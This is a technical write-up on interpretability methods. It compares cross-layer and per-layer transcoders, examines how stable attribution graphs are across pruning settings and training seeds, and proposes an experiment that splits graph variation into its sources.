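The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both MLPs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer together. A per-layer transcoder can't do this, because its first-layer features can't write to the second MLP's output. Its second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

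The table compares the model with what a graph based on this CLT would predict for the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1.

| | Original model | CLT graph |
|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 1 |
| i | 1 | 1 |
| i after e is set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows agree, so the reconstruction error is zero and does not reveal the difference in the last row. That row differs because the CLT graph has no edges from e and g to i. The graph shows the inputs producing e, g and i in parallel, although e and g together produce i.

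The sparsity penalty encourages using one feature that writes to several layers instead of separate features for each layer. Under TopK, a feature counts once however many layers it writes to. Anthropic's recipe also penalizes the decoder directions, but it concatenates a feature's directions for all layers and uses the length of the combined vector. Two directions of length 1 then contribute √2, about 1.41, if they belong to one feature, and 2 if they belong to two features with the same activation. Across ten layers, the totals are 3.16 and 10. The penalty is the same whether the later layers only repeat the first one's result or compute something new from it.

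Since the incentive comes from the training objective, a new seed wouldn't remove it. Several retrained CLTs could well learn similar shortcuts and produce graphs that show the same path, even though the model doesn't use it. The toy model has only 16 inputs, though, so a lookup table needs few features. In a real language model, a table that covered every combination of inputs would often need far too many features, so a CLT should be more likely to learn the intermediate steps.

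### Two accounts of one license

The evidence from real models is less direct. In CLTs trained on GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained on the same data had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers, while in per-layer transcoder graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. Some of this shift toward early layers would occur even in a perfectly faithful CLT, because when a concept persists across layers, a CLT is meant to represent it once, at the layer where it first appears.

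The difference can change a conclusion, as it does for a prompt based on the MIT License, a short text attached to a lot of open-source software. The license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2 2B has memorized this phrase and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features together produce this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model relies mostly on general grammar, with a smaller memorized component that selects the right verb. The CLT graph also has a "sell" group, but it connects mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or fire almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group. A reader of the CLT graph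 would conclude that the model has memorized the text.

The researchers checked the verb features on other texts. The features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up license. This is good evidence that the verb features affect the output on more than one memorized text, and so that the CLT graph leaves out a real part of the mechanism. The rest of the per-layer account could still be wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism and per-layer transcoders can add steps that the model doesn't take.

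The comparison also doesn't establish that the kind of transcoder caused the difference, because it uses one public CLT and one set of per-layer transcoders, which differ in training as well as architecture. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, CLTs agreed less across seeds than per-layer transcoders did, so the verb features could be missing from this CLT by chance. Retraining the CLT with several different seeds would test this. If the verb features appeared in only some runs, the seed would be at least partly responsible, but if they never appeared, the objective or some other part of the training recipe would be the more likely cause.

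### The same concepts on different paths

Two graphs can contain the same concepts but connect them differently. In the toy example above, the CLT writes the correct values of e, g and i, and only the edges from e and g to i are missing. Comparing lists of concepts would not reveal the missing edges.

Most of the agreement between kinds of features is of this weaker sort. Patel and colleagues' method ignores the features' layers, their positions in the prompt, and the edges between them, so it could give two graphs the same supernodes even if Dallas activates Texas in one and has no connection to it in the other. The steering tests go somewhat further by showing that the Texas group affects the answer, but they don't show what activated that group.

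In the Dallas graph for Haiku, suppression and swap experiments on the model itself support the path through Texas. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a CLT would produce such an edge if it folded part of a two-step computation into an early feature. The shortcut may well be real, but a CLT graph could exaggerate its strength, and a second CLT might exaggerate it in the same way.

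Interventions can measure the two routes separately. A researcher first suppresses the Dallas features and records how far the score for "Austin" falls, then repeats this while holding the Texas features at their original values. Suppose the score falls by 4 in the first case and by 1 in the second. About 3 of the 4 points then depend on the change in the Texas features, and the remaining point comes from other routes. Repeating both steps with the Dallas and Texas groups found under another seed would show whether the two graphs share the same path as well as the same concepts. If 3 of the 4 points depended on the Texas features under one seed but only 1 of 4 did under the other, the paths would differ even if both graphs had a supernode labeled "Texas".

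## Separating the seed's effect from other variation, and reducing it

Two graphs of the same prompt can differ even when they come from the same transcoders, because pruning thresholds, example texts and the grouping of features all affect the result. Researchers comparing seeds need a baseline for each of these, or they will attribute its effects to the seed.

### One graph pruned nine ways

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much a graph depends on its pruning thresholds alone. It built one attribution graph for each of 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2 2B and pruned each graph in nine ways. The edges of two pruned versions of the same graph had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33. For 20 prompts on Llama 3.2 1B, the average was 0.35.

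Parekh deliberately chose settings that were far apart, such as thresholds of 60% for nodes and 99% for edges in one version and 90% and 95% in another. Graphs pruned at the same setting should overlap more than these did. But a difference in size alone can produce a low Jaccard score. For the acronym prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the 55 nodes kept at the stricter threshold are all among the 236 kept at the looser one, yet the score is 0.23. Graphs from different seeds can also differ in size at a single threshold, if one transcoder spreads the same influence over more features, so it would help to compare them at equal numbers of nodes as well.

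To find the edges that don't depend on the threshold, Parekh gives each edge e a frequency

s(e) = (number of pruned versions that contain e) / (number of versions)

Edges with a frequency of 1 form the consensus graph, which is about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that appear in any version. Other edges with a frequency of at least 0.5 count as contingent, and the rest as noise. The settings have to be strict on nodes and loose on edges in some versions and the reverse in others, because if each version contained the next smaller one, the consensus would be the smallest version.

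Parekh reports that, on Gemma, the consensus keeps 81% of the influence, but this figure is hard to interpret. A random sample of a fortieth of the edges should keep far less than 81%, yet the consensus beat such samples on only 37 of the 50 prompts.

A patching test gives better evidence. Parekh took the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer, inserted them into the original prompt, and measured how far the output moved toward the other answer. Over 20 prompts, the consensus nodes shifted the output by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for equally many random nodes and 34.2 for all nodes in any version. Nodes with similar influence to the consensus nodes shifted it by only 1.6. Oddly, this is less than the random nodes did, so the size of the consensus graph's advantage is uncertain. An edge's frequency only weakly predicted the effect of removing it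 (a rank correlation of 0.29).

The same count would be useful across seeds only after matching their features. Without matching, the only edges common to every seed's graph would be those that run directly from tokens or error nodes to logits.

Feature matches don't reliably carry over between pairs of seeds. If a feature in seed A has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one in seed B, which has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with one in seed C, the features in A and C can still be perpendicular. With three or more seeds, a researcher should require every pair of features in a matched set to meet the similarity threshold, or count edges between supernodes instead.

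The frequencies for each seed also need to stay separate, because averaging them across seeds can hide whether an edge depends on the threshold or the seed. For example, an edge that survives half the prunings under every seed depends on the threshold, while an edge that survives all the prunings under half the seeds and none under the others depends on the seed, but both have an average frequency of 0.5.

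### Variation from the choice of examples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits made of a model's own attention heads and MLPs, with no learned dictionary. Their method scores each edge on every example in a dataset, averages the scores and keeps the strongest edges, so the circuit summarizes a behavior over the whole dataset. When they resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.80.

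Some of the variation arises because an edge matters more on some inputs than on others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often close to half the mean. With a fast gradient-based approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The choice of method also mattered. On one task, a variant of the approximation had an overlap of 0.07 with the median circuit. This is less severe than it sounds, because the circuits had only nine and six edges, and sharing one edge gives that score.

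Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average overlap they measured under resampling was well below that. An attribution graph of one prompt has no dataset to resample, so resampling variation doesn't affect it directly. But when a claim covers a class of prompts, such as two-hop questions, the choice of prompts becomes a source of variation, so a researcher has to test every seed on the same prompts.

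In *CircuitSteer*, which used fixed public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the steering vectors from two draws of example texts agreed much better than the edges did. This contrast partly reflects the use of two different scales, since each vector averages a circuit's decoder directions at one layer. If two equally large sets of perpendicular directions have a Jaccard overlap of J, the cosine between their averages is

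2J / (1 + J)

The features in the two circuits overlapped by 0.86 for toxic text and 0.62 for sycophancy. The shared features alone would give cosines of 0.93 and 0.77. For toxic text, that is enough to account for the actual cosine of 0.90. For sycophancy, the actual cosine of 0.97 is well above 0.77, so the features that changed probably point in much the same directions as the ones they replaced.

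These figures also come from a single pair of draws. Random redraws, compared with the examples used in the main experiments, gave edge overlaps of only 0.43 and 0.22, and cosines of 0.83 and 0.77.

For toxicity, the effect on behavior was more stable than the edges. When the researchers replaced the nontoxic comparison texts with ordinary web text, the edge overlap fell to 0.07, but steering still lowered the toxicity score by 0.118, compared with 0.167 before. Two seeds could likewise produce few shared edges and still support the same intervention. For sycophancy, however, the method had no effect after the same replacement.

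None of these three studies varies a dictionary's seed, and the circuits differ too much in kind for their figures to serve as a baseline for a seed experiment. The experiment therefore has to measure these sources of variation on its own graphs.

### Training dictionaries to agree

Researchers can also try to reduce the seed's effect by changing how they train dictionaries. Agreement between runs is easy to get, since giving every run the same seed would produce it, and starting features at neuron directions would probably increase it. A method should therefore be judged by whether it leads each run to the model's real features rather than only to the same arbitrary choice.

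In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights to the training loss:

λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

They also kept every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and four values of k.

| | No penalty | With penalty |
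|---|---|---|
| Live features shared under the strict rule | Under 2% | About 35% |
| Average cosine with the nearest neighbor, live features | 0.32 or less | About 0.7 |
| Live features at k = 40 | 16,384 | 1,699 |

A feature counts as live here if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the live features, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentages did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

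Peng and colleagues found that smaller dictionaries agree better across seeds, so an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features might agree just as well. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

They also tested whether adding a feature's decoder direction to the model changed the generated text in the expected way. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalized SAE, but they could only test features with a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalized SAE. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalized SAE's rate falls to 8.0%, so this is weak evidence that the surviving features are truer.

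The penalty might also help transcoders by shrinking what is left of their random initialization. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, many encoder directions stayed close to where they were initialized, and a weight penalty steadily shrinks any part of an encoder that training doesn't reinforce.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs into one. In their simpler method, naive bagging, the eight differ only in their starting weights, and the ensemble averages their outputs. This is the same as putting all their features into one dictionary and dividing each activation by eight. In the other method, boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed.

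Gadgil and colleagues' stability score is the average cosine between a feature and its closest counterpart in four other runs. On Gemma-2 2B, it was 0.63 for bagging, 0.58 for boosting, and 0.27 for a single SAE with as many features as the ensemble. But bagging doesn't make any individual feature more reproducible. It gives each feature more chances to recur, because the four other runs contain 32 separately trained SAEs instead of four. A feature that recurs in 10% of SAEs has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four, and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32.

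Bagging could still be useful for attribution graphs because it would give more weight to features that recur across transcoders. Suppose each layer has eight transcoders that each contribute an eighth of the output. A feature that all eight learned would appear as eight near-copies whose outgoing edges add up to full strength, while a feature that only one learned would have edges an eighth as strong.

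The disadvantage is that it would have about eight times as many feature nodes and 64 times as many edges between them, and an ablation would have to remove every copy of a feature. This problem probably affected Gadgil and colleagues' results when they removed 20 gender-related features to make a classifier less biased. Bagging did worse than the single large SAE in all four tests, while boosting did better. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary avoids most copies by leaving out near-duplicates.

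Another approach gives every run the same rule for choosing among equivalent dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) does this by putting features in a strict order. Training randomly cuts off the end of the list, so the earliest features have to reconstruct as much as possible by themselves. Consistency improved on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M.

The two-basis example shows how such a rule could produce agreement on the wrong features. Suppose half the activations are 3d₁ + d₂ and the other half are 3d₁ + 2d₂. The best single direction for reconstructing them lies 27 degrees from d₁ and 18 degrees from b₁. Transcoders trained with different seeds could all learn this direction first, even if the model's features are d₁ and d₂.

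In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs in parallel and added a penalty to the loss for differences between their features. In a synthetic test with 512 true features, they compared two SAEs trained without the penalty. Features closer to a true feature tended to match the other SAE's features more closely (a correlation of 0.625). But each SAE also had up to about 15 features that closely matched the other SAE's and were unlike any true feature. Adding the penalty and restarting SAEs that had too many inactive features removed these shared false features and recovered more of the true ones.

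That is a real improvement, but on a language model, agreement between SAEs trained together would show little, because the loss requires it. A fair test would train two groups separately and compare an SAE from one with an SAE from the other.

The clearest evidence that a method can find features closer to the true ones comes from Choi and colleagues, who dropped the encoder and calculated the best activations for each input throughout training. In 16 synthetic settings, their method recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly, even where ordinary SAEs failed. On four real models, its consistency between seeds was 0.84 for directions, only 1.9% higher than the best competitor, and 0.78 for activations, 13.3% higher. The gain for activations matters more for attribution graphs because activations determine which nodes a graph contains.

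This method doesn't work for transcoders without changes. It calculates feature activations from the vector that the features reconstruct, which for a transcoder is the MLP's output. The MLP would have to run first, so the transcoder could no longer replace it.

### An experiment on whole graphs

A direct test looks feasible for per-layer transcoders. Training ten full sets for Gemma 3 4B would take about 1,000 GPU-hours at Shabalin and Piotrowski's rate of about 100 per seed. That is roughly a quarter of the estimate for one large cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Gemma 2 9B.

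Nine of the sets could pair each of three choices of starting weights with each of three data orders, which would separate the two effects. The tenth could repeat one of the nine exactly, to measure how much variation comes from GPU calculations, which don't always give identical results.

Per-layer transcoders train independently, so a researcher could also combine transcoders from different seeds without further training. For example, if the Texas step disappears when only the layer 10 transcoder comes from another seed, that transcoder accounts for the difference. This doesn't work with CLTs, because their layers train together.

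The rest of the experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose the prompts, matching rules, pruning settings and criteria for agreement in advance, as Li did with the criteria for the SAE study. The prompts should include acronyms and rhymes, where the seed seems likely to matter, as well as two-hop questions.
2. Build every graph with the same pruning setting, then prune each saved graph again at several others. In Parekh's study, pruning and comparing the versions took only 0.19 seconds beyond building the graph.
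3. Group the features of each graph five times, with new random starts or new probes.
4. Mix the groups from all the seeds and have someone label them without knowing the seed or the prompt. Including some groups twice would show how consistent the labels are.
5. Suppress the labeled groups in the original model, and swap in groups from other prompts, as in the change from Texas to California.

For single features, Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect when removed, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. The table lists possible measures for all five levels of agreement.

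| Level | Comparison between seeds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Share of influence on features whose match is active at the same token | The other seed's activity at a random position |
| Edges | Graph reconstruction score and sign agreement | Maps refitted to a randomly rotated dictionary |
| Paths | Share of path strength found in both graphs | Randomly shuffled feature matches |
| Supernodes | Difference between the effects of removing each seed's group | Groups from repeated runs on one graph |
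| Conclusion | Share of prompts with the same labeled mechanism and matching interventions | Two people labeling one graph |

### Dividing up the variation

Consider a number that describes one graph, such as the share of the Dallas features' effect on "Austin" that goes through the Texas group. With three choices of starting weights, three data orders and five groupings, each prompt gives 45 values. Their variance has four parts:

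V = V_start + V_order + V_run + V_group

V_run is the variation specific to one combination of starting weights and data order. The exact repeat shows how much of it comes from the GPU. A standard analysis of variance calculates a mean square M for each source, and the parts follow from these:

V_group = M_group

V_run = (M_run − M_group) / 5

V_start = (M_start − M_run) / 15

V_order = (M_order − M_run) / 15

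Each divisor is the number of values averaged, which is five for each run and 15 for each choice of starting weights or data order.

Suppose V_start is 0.010, V_order 0.004, V_run 0.002 and V_group 0.009. Grouping then causes 36% of the total variance, and a researcher who grouped each graph only once would attribute that 36% to retraining. Averaging five groupings per graph would reduce the variance from grouping to 0.0018, about 10% of the new total.

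Overlap scores describe pairs of graphs, so they need a different calculation. A researcher can average the disagreement separately for pairs that differ only in grouping, only in data order, only in starting weights, or in both data order and starting weights. Li's data-order pair allows a rough version of this for SAEs, and it suggests that most of the disagreement between active features' graphs occurs even when the starting weights are the same.

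Pruning settings are deliberate choices, so the variance across them would mean little. It is more useful to check whether the differences between seeds persist at every setting.

How a seed's effect varies across prompts matters more than its total effect. If a seed lowers the share through Texas, or the corresponding state in other prompts, by a similar amount on every two-hop question, its transcoders probably have a general bias. If it lowers the share on only a few questions, they probably lack particular features.

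Nine sets should be enough to estimate averages, but they leave much doubt about any one conclusion. Even if the Texas step appeared in all nine, it could still be missing under up to 28% of new seeds, at 95% confidence. With two seeds, the limit would be 78%. These figures hold only if the sets are independent. The nine share starting weights and data orders, so their true limit is somewhat higher.

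To check an important conclusion, a researcher could retrain only the layers that contain the relevant features. Retraining six layers with 30 new seeds would take about 540 GPU-hours. If the step appeared under all 30 seeds, the upper limit on how often reseeding those layers would remove it would fall to about 10%.
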